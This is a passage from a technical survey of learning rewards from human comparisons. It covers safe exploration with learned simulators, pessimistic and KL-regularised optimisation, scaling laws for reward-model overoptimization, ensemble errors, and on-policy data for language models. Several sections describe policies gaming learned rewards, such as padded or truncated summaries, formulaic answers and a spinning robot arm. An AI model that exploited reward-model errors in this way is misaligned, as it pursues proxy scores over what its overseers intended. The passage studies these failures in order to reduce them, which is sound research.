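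Rahtz and colleagues tested this directly in the 2022 study. They threw out every trajectory in which a contractor had fallen or touched a block, trained a new dynamics model on the rest, collected new sketches of its clips and fitted new reward models. The agents were about as safe as before in both versions of the arena. So Shah's conclusion does not hold for these tasks, since an agent learned to avoid falls from data in which nobody fell.

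His premise may still be right, since the study doesn't report whether the new simulator could depict a fall. The simulator didn't have to depict one, because contractors gave the minimum reward for being close to the edge, and an agent that stays away from the edge won't fall. The safe data contained plenty of approaches to the edge, because careful explorers often walk near edges.

This works only for dangers that people can see coming. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, with no intermediate step between holding the cup and dropping it. They suggest training the simulator on plastic cups and hoping that it generalises. The agent may also be unable to keep a wide margin from the danger. It made the most mistakes around the red blocks, which stood between it and the apples. Finally, people have to recognise the danger when they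 see it, and the researchers doubt they always will when more capable systems tamper with their own rewards.

In the newest work, Kazantzidis and colleagues side with Shah in practice. They say the simulator's training data should include failures, either past ones or staged ones such as a vehicle rolling gently into foam barriers. For their own simulator, they recorded 600 games and deliberately drove off the road in some of them. Their claim of no unsafe states during training covers only what happens after those recordings. Anyone who plans to rely on safe data alone could check whether the recordings show how each accident they fear would begin.

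### Newer ways to invent clips

Optimising a clip is slow. When Kazantzidis and colleagues ran ReQueST on Car Racing, each 50-step clip took 3 minutes and 14 seconds to compute, so the 75 clips used for their best ReQueST model took four hours. Their alternative is to let a person play the game inside the learned simulator with the arrow keys and crash as often as they like, which took five minutes for ten games.

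Kazantzidis and colleagues found that, with the same kind of label, clips from the person's games led to a higher score than optimised clips at every number of labels they tried. For the best model of each kind, the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The person's clips were also more varied. But a person shows the mistakes they can think of, and Tien and colleagues' folded, spinning robot arm suggests that agents find others. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest having the person play first and then running a few rounds of optimisation to fill the gaps, which seems sensible, though they did not test it.

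Their full method, DROPJ, asks a person whether each of two clips is safe, and which is better only if both are. When just one clip is safe, the reward model's target is a probability of 1 that the person prefers it. When both are safe, the target for the better clip is 0.75. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a difference in total reward of ln 3, or about 1.1. No finite difference gives a probability of 1, so training toward that target keeps pushing the two totals apart, which makes safety count for more than speed.

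The car trained in this way slowed down for bends and spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on plain comparisons, but it scored somewhat lower. Cars trained on plain comparisons were no safer than those trained on labels. These results come from ten drives per model and mostly one person's answers, but a car trained on a second person's answers got a similar score and spent no time on the grass. The method still worked when up to about 10% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong, but failed beyond 15%.

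A poor simulator did less harm than one might expect. With 25 recorded games instead of 600, the simulator could barely draw a bend, yet the car still drove fairly well. With 10, planning failed. The simulator's faults still wasted labelling time. Both people skipped 172 of the 600 pairs, partly because the clips contained things that made no sense.

*PRIMT* (2025) uses large pretrained models to write the trajectories. It takes a trajectory that won a comparison, finds a step that seems to have decided the result, and changes that step so that the trajectory should now lose. The two versions differ in little else, which should help the reward model identify the step that mattered. For Hopper, they might be the same half-turn with a good landing and a bad one. A language model checks that the altered version is worse, so any errors it consistently makes will end up in the labels.

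Researchers have also begun to use comparisons to improve simulators. *WorldReward* (2026) trains a reward model on pairs of videos that two video generators made from the same picture and camera path. The reward model judges the generated video, not whether an agent in it behaves well. In *RENEW* (2026), a labeller compares possible predictions of what happens next. This is closer to the problem here, because a program that searches a simulator for high predicted reward can exploit the simulator's errors as well as the reward model's.

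Training a simulator from nothing with comparisons is impractical, because it took about a million of them to match the accuracy gained from 1,000 recorded steps. But 1,600 comparisons were enough to reduce an existing simulator's errors in the regions most open to exploitation. The labeller in the million-comparison test was a program that knew the true next state. A person would have to rely on a general sense of how things move, which may be good enough for a car on ice but probably not for a robot's joint torques.

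## Keeping the policy where the learned reward can be trusted

Exploration, demonstrations and invented clips all give the reward model labels for new kinds of behavior. Another remedy is to limit how far the policy can move into behavior the reward model has no labels for, without adding labels there. This is useful when nobody can collect more comparisons, and developers of language models commonly do it even when they can collect more.

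### Subtracting uncertainty or penalising distance

Pessimism lowers the predicted reward of behaviour that the reward model is unsure about:

pessimistic reward = predicted reward − k × uncertainty

The uncertainty is often the standard deviation of the predictions in an ensemble, and a larger k makes the agent more cautious. Suppose the models predict a reward of 5 for one jump, with an uncertainty of 4, and 3 for another, with an uncertainty of 0.5. If k is 1, subtracting the uncertainty leaves rewards of 1 and 2.5, so the agent chooses the second jump. It would choose the first if k were below about 0.57. RUNE adds the same kind of uncertainty to the reward instead, to encourage exploration.

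A stricter version uses the lowest prediction in the ensemble. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies this worst-case rule to a method that trains language models on comparisons without a separate reward model.

The alternative is to penalise distance from a reference policy, usually the policy before reinforcement learning began:

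average predicted reward − λ × KL(policy, reference)

The KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's choices, of the logarithm of the ratio between each choice's probability under the new policy and its probability under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy picks the first jump 1% of the time and the second 99%. A policy that always picks the first has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6, while one that always picks the second has a KL divergence of about 0.01. With λ at 1, their scores are 0.4 and 2.99. The best policy under this penalty picks the first jump about 7% of the time.

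The KL penalty depends on how rarely the reference policy made a choice, not on how uncertain the choice's reward is. If the reference policy picked both jumps equally often, the penalty would be the same for both, and the agent would favour the one with a predicted reward of 5. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) also point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the labelled examples often come from a different policy than the reference, so staying close to the reference doesn't guarantee staying close to the labelled examples. And the penalty discourages changes even where the reward model is right.

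### What pessimism guarantees with a fixed set of comparisons

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved that maximising a reward fitted to comparisons can fail however many comparisons there are. In their example with four actions, the action with the highest fitted reward falls short of the best one by at least 0.1 on average. Choosing the action pessimistically instead makes the shortfall shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

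Suppose people compare jump A with jump B thousands of times, but compare jump C with A only once. A is the best jump and C is worth 1 point less, so C has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If C wins, it has never lost, so raising its learned reward always improves the fit, and the agent chooses C. The agent therefore gives up at least 0.27 points on average, and more comparisons of A with B don't reduce this loss. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would choose A because C's reward is so uncertain.

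Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. Let x be the difference between a policy's average features and those of a reference point, such as the most common behaviour in the data. The policy's score is

fitted reward for x − f × √(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x)

Here Σ records how much the compared pairs differed in each feature, and f bounds the fitting error, which shrinks roughly as √(d/n). The square root in the score is essentially the quantity that Zhan and colleagues' reward-agnostic method maximises to find informative comparisons. The score needs a reference point because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

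Suppose 99% of the pairs differ by 1 unit in how far Hopper rotates, and 1% differ by 1 unit in how well it lands. The square root is about 1 for a policy that rotates 1 unit further than the reference and 10 for a policy that lands 1 unit better, so the penalty for the second policy is ten times as large. The pessimistic policy's shortfall is at most proportional to f times the square root for the best policy. The same guarantee therefore requires 100 times as many comparisons if the best policy differs from the reference in landing rather than in rotation. Zhu and colleagues show that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case, apart from constant factors.

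Zhan and colleagues, in their work on fixed comparisons, drop the assumption of a weighted sum. Their method has two steps:

1. Keep every reward function that explains the comparisons almost as well as the best-fitting one.
2. For each policy, find the reward function that makes it look worst relative to some reference behaviour, and choose the policy with the best of these worst cases.

In the earlier Hopper example, both recorded jumps were worth 1 point. A strong take-off with a tuck was not in the data and could be worth either 2 points or 0. Relative to the recorded jumps, its worst case is −1, while theirs is 0, so the method stays with the recorded jumps.

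Pessimism also reduces the coverage the guarantee requires. If an agent maximises the fitted reward, the bound from visitation ratios requires the data to cover both the best policy and the one the agent learns. With pessimism, the data need to cover only the best policy, or another policy we want to match. If the reference behaviour is the behaviour in the data, the new policy will also, with high probability, do at least as well as that behaviour. This assumes that the true reward is among the functions the method considers.

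Zhan and colleagues proved that covering each step separately is not always enough. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) still gives a guarantee based on step-by-step coverage of a single policy, so it must rely on conditions that Zhan and colleagues' counterexamples violate.

When people compare single actions, greedily taking the action with the highest fitted advantage can also be safe. Zhan and colleagues prove a guarantee for this approach, provided that the data cover the states the best policy visits and include every action there, and that near-ties between actions are rare.

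Neither pessimistic method transfers directly to deep networks. Searching all plausible rewards for the worst one is computationally hard in general, and Zhu and colleagues' formula needs fixed features. They argue that their analysis still gives a reason for penalties that keep a language model close to its original policy, since these also keep it close to the data.

### How true reward rises and then falls

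*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as a language model moves away from its starting policy. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the "true" reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its answers to 90,000 comparisons. They then optimised against the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by drawing n responses and keeping the one with the highest predicted reward.

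The true reward first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the curves well:

best of n: true reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the first curve peaks at a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses. At a KL divergence of 16, the gain has disappeared. Gao and colleagues fitted the first curve to results for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

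Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the true reward, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely helped. A larger policy did not exploit the reward model more. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. In both cases, the true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

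*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. Leaving out the reward model therefore doesn't remove the problem. Correcting for answer length didn't remove it either, and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues did not find a clear rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

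gain in true reward ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true reward, and smaller reward models were trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

According to this rule, the KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A tighter limit wastes information in the comparisons, while a looser one makes the policy more likely to exploit errors in the learned reward. More data helps slowly, since going from 1,000 to 1 million comparisons doubles the logarithm and raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The theory treats each response as one independent draw, so it may not apply to robots whose actions affect later states.

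A KL penalty can also fail completely. Suppose the reward model overrates one response by 1,000 points, and the reference policy gives that response one time in a million. Raising its probability to 1% increases the average predicted reward by about 10 points, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08. The other 99% of responses are unchanged, so the policy is no better. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can happen when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. With light-tailed errors, loosening the penalty does lead to high true reward. The reward models they tested appeared to have light-tailed errors, but they warn that future ones may not.

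### Errors that every model in the ensemble shares

Pessimism based on an ensemble works only if the models disagree where they are wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pretraining five language models that differed only in their random seeds and fine-tuning each five times on human preferences. At the largest model size, the 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out summaries, 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They disagreed much more about the outputs of a policy trained on one of them, especially if they came from different pretraining runs.

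Ensembles of five reward models led to better policies than single models, and ensembles whose members differed in pretraining worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Ensembles also improved the trade-off between reward and KL divergence, so combining an ensemble with a KL penalty makes sense. Eisenstein and colleagues tried the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation, and found the minimum worse than the others.

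But some exploits earned high rewards from every reward model in the ensemble. Summaries were too short when policies were trained for factual accuracy and too long when they were trained for summary quality, and assistants overused formulaic answers. An ensemble would probably not have helped with Tien and colleagues' spinning robot arm either, since every model would have been trained on the same misleading data.

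Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula to show how much averaging helps. If J models have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of the error in their mean is

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

With five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the averaged error is 0.6σ², and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5σ². In the earlier example with 1,000 rare states, averaging five independent models cut the largest overestimate from 3.2 to 1.4. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging cuts it only to about 2.5.

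The uncertainty penalty also misses errors that the models share. With five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.9, the error in their mean is typically about 0.96σ, but the spread between them is only about 0.28σ. If every model overrates a response by 2 points, their scores are the same as if the response were 2 points better and the models rated it correctly. Afrin and Shihab conclude that one can't distinguish these cases using the scores alone, so finding a shared error requires outside evidence, such as an exact check of the answer or a judge whose errors are independent.

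*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training with a larger ensemble of reward models brings the policy closer to the best one if the models' errors average out, but closer to the policy for the wrong reward if the models share a bias. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model was trained to solve school mathematics problems using several other models' judgements. Training went more smoothly than with one judge, but eventually the predicted reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as it had with one. McKinney and colleagues' success with five networks in a grid world is therefore encouraging only where the networks make different errors.

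### OPRIDE: ten comparisons from stored data

In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) start with recorded trajectories that have no rewards and ask for just ten comparisons of 50-step clips. The agent never acts in the environment during training. The method chooses comparisons that should help identify the best policy, then uses the learned reward pessimistically.

To choose a comparison, OPRIDE trains several reward models and, for each one, a value function that estimates future reward. It then looks for the two clips whose difference in value varies most between the value functions. Suppose one value function gives the left clip 8 and the right clip 3, and another gives them 4 and 6. The first puts the left clip 5 points ahead and the second puts it 2 points behind, so they differ by 7 points. If they instead gave the clips 8 and 7, and 4 and 3, their values for each clip would differ,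 but both would put the left clip 1 point ahead, so the answer would add little information.

After the ten answers, OPRIDE labels every recorded step with the average of the reward models' predictions. It then trains a policy on the recordings, but lowers the discount factor at steps where the value functions disagree most, so that overestimated future rewards have less influence. If the next state has an estimated value of 50, lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.7 reduces its contribution from 49.5 to 35. Lowered discount factors between 0.7 and 0.8 worked best.

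Yang and colleagues tested the two parts separately on seven simulated robot-arm tasks. The table shows the average scores, where 100 is expert level.

| Choice of comparisons | Lower discount where uncertain | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | no | 45.8 |
| Random | yes | 58.1 |
| Disagreement between models | yes | 56.8 |
| OPRIDE's rule | yes | 83.5 |

Pessimism helped, but the choice of comparisons mattered more. About two-thirds of the last improvement over random choice came from two tasks, peg insertion and sweeping. Choosing comparisons by ordinary disagreement again did no better than choosing them at random.

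OPRIDE averaged 61.3 across all 24 robot-arm tasks, compared with 52.5 for IDRL, the next best method, and it was best or tied for best on 19 of them. Across six tasks in which a four-legged robot navigates a maze, it averaged 57, compared with 53 for IDRL, and was best on three. All these results are averages of five runs.

Training on recordings can work even with a meaningless reward, because the learning algorithm keeps the agent close to recorded behaviour. Yang and colleagues checked this by setting every reward to zero. On the task of pushing an object, the agent scored 57.5, almost the same as with OPRIDE (59.1) and far above the best of the four rival methods (30.7), so a bad learned reward can be worse than none. On sweeping, the agent scored only 29.0 with zero reward and 78.5 with OPRIDE, which is much better evidence that the ten answers were useful.

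### PAWS: learning from whole segments

Most methods use the learned reward model to score single steps, although many ways of dividing credit between steps fit the same human preferences. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) avoids relying on any one division by scoring only whole segments when updating the policy.

PAWS first fits an advantage function to the comparisons, following Knox and colleagues' regret model. It then trains the policy to imitate the recorded segments, giving each segment a weight of

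exp(total advantage / λ)

These weights maximise the predicted advantage within a limit on the KL divergence from the recorded segments. The policy learns most from the best segments but trains only on actions in the data.

Choosing λ by hand is difficult, so PAWS sets it through the effective number of segments. This is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For four segments with advantages of 2, 1, 0 and −1, it is about 2.1 if λ is 1 and 3.7 if λ is 4. As λ increases, training goes from concentrating on a few segments to weighting them almost equally.

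The table shows average success on ten simulated robot-arm tasks over ten runs. Behaviour cloning imitates recorded behaviour. Preference Transformer was the strongest competing method.

| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 46.2% | 57.3% |
| Contrastive preference learning | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1% | 73.5% |
| PAWS, weighting single steps | 40% | 67% |
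| PAWS, weighting whole segments | 50.8% | 78.3% |

PAWS, which weights whole segments, beat the strongest rival by about 5 percentage points with 500 comparisons, but its lead was negligible with 50. On four walking and running tasks, the better of two versions of PAWS beat every rival with either number of comparisons. The simulated labeller judged segments by advantage, as PAWS assumes people do. This may have favoured PAWS over methods that assume people add up rewards.

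Taranovic and colleagues also asked ten people for 50 comparisons on each of two tasks. PAWS succeeded at opening a door 86% of the time, compared with 77% for the best rival. The difference on pressing a button was too small to be meaningful.

With 500 comparisons, PAWS worked best when the effective number of segments was 10% of the total. With 50 comparisons, a much larger share worked better, which keeps the policy closer to the data. Aouad and colleagues similarly found that the KL limit should grow with the number of comparisons.

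Every step in a segment gets the same weight, so PAWS also imitates the bad parts of a good segment. If Hopper's best recorded segments all contain a half-turn and a clumsy landing, the policy will learn both. In these experiments, each segment came from a single policy of fairly constant quality, so segments that mix good and bad behavior were probably less common than they would be in other data.

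### The price of staying close

Pessimism lowers the score of all unfamiliar behaviour, even when it is good. If a strong take-off with a tuck is really worth 2 points, the cautious agent gives up a point on every jump. If the recordings of Hopper show only standing and falling, PAWS can't teach it a backflip.

A KL limit also restricts how much the policy can improve. Aouad and colleagues prove that if the true rewards of the available responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a limit of K allows a gain in true reward of at most σ√(2K), even with a perfect reward model. A limit of 2 therefore allows a gain of at most 2σ, and doubling that requires a limit of 8. This restriction may be acceptable when the reference is a language model that already writes well, but a randomly initialised Hopper policy is a poor reference.

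While people are still giving feedback, pessimism also makes underestimated rewards harder to correct, because it steers the agent away from uncertain states. OPRIDE avoids this problem by selecting disputed clips for feedback and applying pessimism only when it trains the final policy.

Zhou, Luo and Huang (2026), in *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL under Uncertainty Estimation*, loosen the restriction without letting the agent act. In a recorded state, the policy proposes a new action, and a labeller says whether it is better than the recorded one. Another network scores how closely each proposal resembles the data, from 0 to 1, and the method asks only about proposals that score above

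mean score of the data − n × standard deviation

If the mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the threshold is 0.8 when n is 1 and 0.6 when n is 3. A larger n lets the policy learn about more distant actions, but the recordings provide less information about where those actions lead.

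## Keeping comparisons current when training language models

Limiting how far the policy can move keeps it near the labelled data. Developers of language models can also update the labelled data as the policy changes, because the model can easily generate new responses for a person or another AI system to compare.

Here the language model is the policy, and a segment is a whole response. A person compares two responses to the same prompt, so they no longer have to judge clips that begin in different situations. Researchers usually treat the whole response as one action, so coverage depends on which responses the comparisons include. A response is on-policy if the current model wrote it, and off-policy if an earlier version, a different model or a person did.

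In the standard procedure, a developer fine-tunes a model on example answers, collects comparisons between pairs of its responses, fits a reward model and then starts reinforcement learning. All the comparisons are therefore between responses the model gave before reinforcement learning changed it. Christiano and colleagues' Pong agents did badly when all their comparisons came at the start.

### Why more of the same comparisons may not help

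Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 150 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per word. If the original language model writes answers of 50 to 150 words, the best-fitting amount is positive, so reinforcement learning makes the answers longer. Once they run to 200 or 300 words, the amount that best fits comparisons between them would be negative, but training the reward model on more comparisons of short answers would still give a positive amount.

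Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama give the general argument in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. With unlimited comparisons of the original model's responses, training finds the reward model that best fits those responses. On the updated model's responses, this reward model has at least as high a loss as the one that best fits the new responses, and the two losses are usually equal only at the first update. The estimate is therefore inconsistent, meaning that more data doesn't bring it to the right value. As a result, training generally pushes the language model in the wrong direction too.

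The argument assumes that the reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly. If it could, and the original model had some chance of writing every response, one reward function would fit best everywhere, and training on enough comparisons would recover it. A very large reward model may come close to representing preferences exactly, but a real dataset would still contain few or none of the responses that the original model rarely wrote.

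A developer can respond by collecting new comparisons in rounds, refitting the reward model during training without asking people again, reweighting the old comparisons, or seeking out unusual responses to label.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

The method in *Off-policy corrected reward modeling* needs no new labels. It gives more weight to old comparisons between responses that the updated model is now likely to write. The weight of a comparison between responses A and B is

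w = [new(A) × new(B)] / [old(A) × old(B)]

where old and new are the probabilities that the original and updated models give to each response. How likely a person is to prefer A over B doesn't depend on which model wrote them, so it cancels out.

Suppose the original model answers a prompt with A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. After some training, it answers with A 10% of the time, B 30% and C 60%. Out of 1,000 pairs of responses drawn from the original model, 460 contain the same response twice and provide no information about the reward. The table shows the other 540.

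| Pair | Number in the old data | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 360 | 0.17 | 60 |
| A and C | 120 | 1 | 120 |
| B and C | 60 | 6 | 360 |

The weighted numbers match what we would expect from 1,000 pairs drawn from the updated model. But 360 of the 540 now come from only 60 real answers, so a few mistakes by the labeller do much more harm. These 540 comparisons are worth about 127 equally weighted ones, by the formula PAWS uses for its effective number of segments.

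The weights get far larger with real responses, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the short pieces of text that the model writes one at a time. If the updated model makes each token in a pair of 50-token responses 10% more likely, the weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. Part of the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so if the largest weight rises from 1 to 6, keeping that part the same size takes 36 times as many comparisons.

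In their language-model experiments, they therefore flattened the weights. They divided the new probability by a mixture of 90% old and 10% new probability, which keeps every weight below 10, then raised the result to the power 0.001. This turns a weight of 10 into 1.002 and a weight of one in a million into 0.986. A pair has to become about 10⁴⁶ times less likely before its weight falls to 0.9. Long responses can become that much less likely, for instance if the updated model makes each of 100 tokens about a third as likely, but the flattened weights mostly leave the data unchanged.

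### What the corrected reward achieved

Refitting the reward model after every update would take too long, so Ackermann and colleagues work in stages:

1. Train the language model against the current reward model for 100,000 responses.
2. Calculate new weights for the old comparisons and refit the reward model.
3. Measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, because the refitted reward model should be most accurate there.
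4. Reset the network that estimates future reward, and repeat.

A large reward model, instead of people, labeled the comparisons and evaluated the results. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model's response to a reference response. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The column for ordinary reinforcement learning uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard policy gradient method, except for the largest model, which uses a closely related method.

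| Task and model | Before training | DPO | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Corrected, 2 stages | Corrected, 3 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
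| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The three-stage version beat ordinary reinforcement learning in every row, though only the first row's result is an average over several runs. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model, supplied the labels and the judgements instead, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

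Whether the weights caused the improvement is much less clear. In a separate test with one run per version, ordinary PPO reached 59.6% and the three-stage method reached 71.7%. Keeping the first reward model and changing only the reference for the KL penalty gave 67.5%, about two-thirds of the improvement. Loosening the original penalty also helped, but less than the full method. A test that isolates the effect of the weights would have to change the reference and refit the reward model with all weights equal.

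The best evidence for the weights themselves comes from a toy problem with a two-dimensional action and a tiny reward network, where Ackermann and colleagues didn't flatten the weights. Ordinary training stagnated, while the corrected version came close to the best policy in three stages. For language models, the safer conclusion is that moving the KL reference in stages takes little extra compute and worked well. Reweighting requires the original model's probability for every response, so it doesn't suit comparisons from unknown sources, and it can't provide information about kinds of response that nobody has labelled.

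### Refitting without asking people again

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between updating the policy and updating the reward model on comparisons of the policy's outputs, without new human labels. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) also updates the reward model from on-policy responses. One of its simpler baselines takes a group of responses to the same prompt and trains the reward model as though a person had preferred the response with the highest predicted reward to the one with the lowest.

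A reward model retrained on its own labels can reinforce its mistakes. If it gives a padded answer 3 points and a good short one 1 point, retraining on that pair widens the gap. Ackermann and colleagues tested an earlier method that retrains the reward model on the policy's outputs with synthetic labels. It did worse than ordinary PPO in three of the four settings they tried. On summaries with Qwen, for example, it scored 72.8% against PPO's 80.5%.

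*Cooper* (2025) also updates both models in every training step, but its reward model receives a reference answer along with the response. This outside information makes the approach more promising where reference answers exist, as in mathematics, than for open-ended writing.

### Fresh responses and fresh answers

Experiments on "online" and "offline" training are easy to misread because the responses the policy trains on, the human answers used to learn the reward, or both can be fresh.

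| Arrangement | Responses used to train the policy | Human comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed dataset | stored | old |
| Reinforcement learning with a fixed reward model | fresh | old |
| Collecting comparisons during training | fresh | fresh |

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared the first two arrangements, using the same loss and the same human comparisons for both. In the online version, they sampled fresh pairs from the current policy and labelled them with a preference model fitted to those comparisons. Online training reached higher peak performance on all four datasets, which covered summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat, and it generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The difference at the peak was larger for summaries and helpfulness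 than for the other two.

Neither the wider variety of the fresh responses nor the mediocre quality of the stored ones convincingly explained the difference, and larger policies didn't remove it. Offline training did improve when the stored responses resembled what the starting model would write. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tajwar and colleagues, also in 2024, found on-policy sampling generally preferable.

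Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the effect of fresh human answers in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. Their "offline" method is the table's second arrangement, since the policy trains on its own current responses while the reward model learns only from comparisons of the starting model's responses. They compared it with three other methods. The first collected comparisons in rounds of 25,600, the second updated both models after every 64 answers, and the third did the same as the second but also chose which responses to compare. All three did much better than the offline method with the same number of answers. The third needed fewer than 20,000 answers to match the offline method with 200,000.

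The Google DeepMind researchers used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma language model and simulated the human answers with a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. The same simulator judged the results, so exploiting its flaws would have counted as an improvement. The researchers also project a thousandfold saving, with a million answers achieving what would take a billion offline. I would put little weight on that figure because it extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many answers as they collected.

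With continual updating, earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. The policy's reward is the predicted probability that its response beats another, minus one half. A response with a 70% chance of winning gets +0.2, and its rival gets −0.2. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant to both rewards, which prevented the collapse without a lower learning rate. They also penalize KL divergence from a moving average of recent policies, much as Ackermann and colleagues move their reference policy in stages.

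### When stored responses work better

Sun and colleagues found that the best source of responses depends on the model. They trained three models with DPO for two rounds, using either stored responses from a public dataset or fresh ones from the model itself. The same automatic judge labelled both kinds. The table gives win rates on a chat benchmark, corrected for answer length.

| Training data | Llama-3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
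|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Stored | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Fresh | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Stored, then stored | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Stored, then fresh | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

In the first round, training on fresh responses improved Llama-3 three times as much as training on stored ones, but improved Zephyr less than half as much. After a round of stored responses, Zephyr also did much better with fresh ones. Phi-2 mostly did better with stored responses, but improved little with either.

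Sun and colleagues propose that a model first needs varied responses to learn what people prefer, and later needs good responses close to its own. *InCo-DPO* (2025) found a similar pattern. Training Mistral-Base on responses from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much stronger model, worked better than training it on its own responses, but off-policy responses worked less well for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already been instruction-tuned.

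A developer starting with a weak model should probably begin with stored responses from better models, similar to the use of demonstrations in Atari, then switch to fresh responses from their own model when a small trial shows that the fresh ones help more.

### Reward models from a different family

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a developer could download the reward model that scores highest on a benchmark instead of keeping comparisons current. It used a new benchmark in which, for most prompts, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four.

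When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 responses from a fixed language model, their scores on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. The benchmark predicted the results of PPO much less well. The researchers trained Tulu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with 17 different reward models. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Well-matched reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised that average to about 60, but some of the top-scoring reward models often failed to improve it at all.

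Those reward models started from a different model than the policy, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. That model is closely related to Tulu 3, since both come from the same base model and differ only in later training. Results also fell when the reward model was trained on different prompts than those used in PPO. The different starting model hurt results more than the different prompts did, which suggests that coverage isn't the whole explanation.

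Malik and colleagues recommend applying a good reward model's training recipe to one's own model instead of using the finished reward model. They found the same gap with a second strength of KL penalty. The experiment covers one policy and only reward models that split text into the same tokens, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown. The result is still a good reason to run a short training trial before relying on a benchmark score.

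### Seeking out unusual responses

Sampling from the current model produces new kinds of response only as quickly as training makes them more likely. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out that a model may never produce the best response if it gives that response a very low probability. For example, a response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 0.16% chance of appearing in 16 samples.

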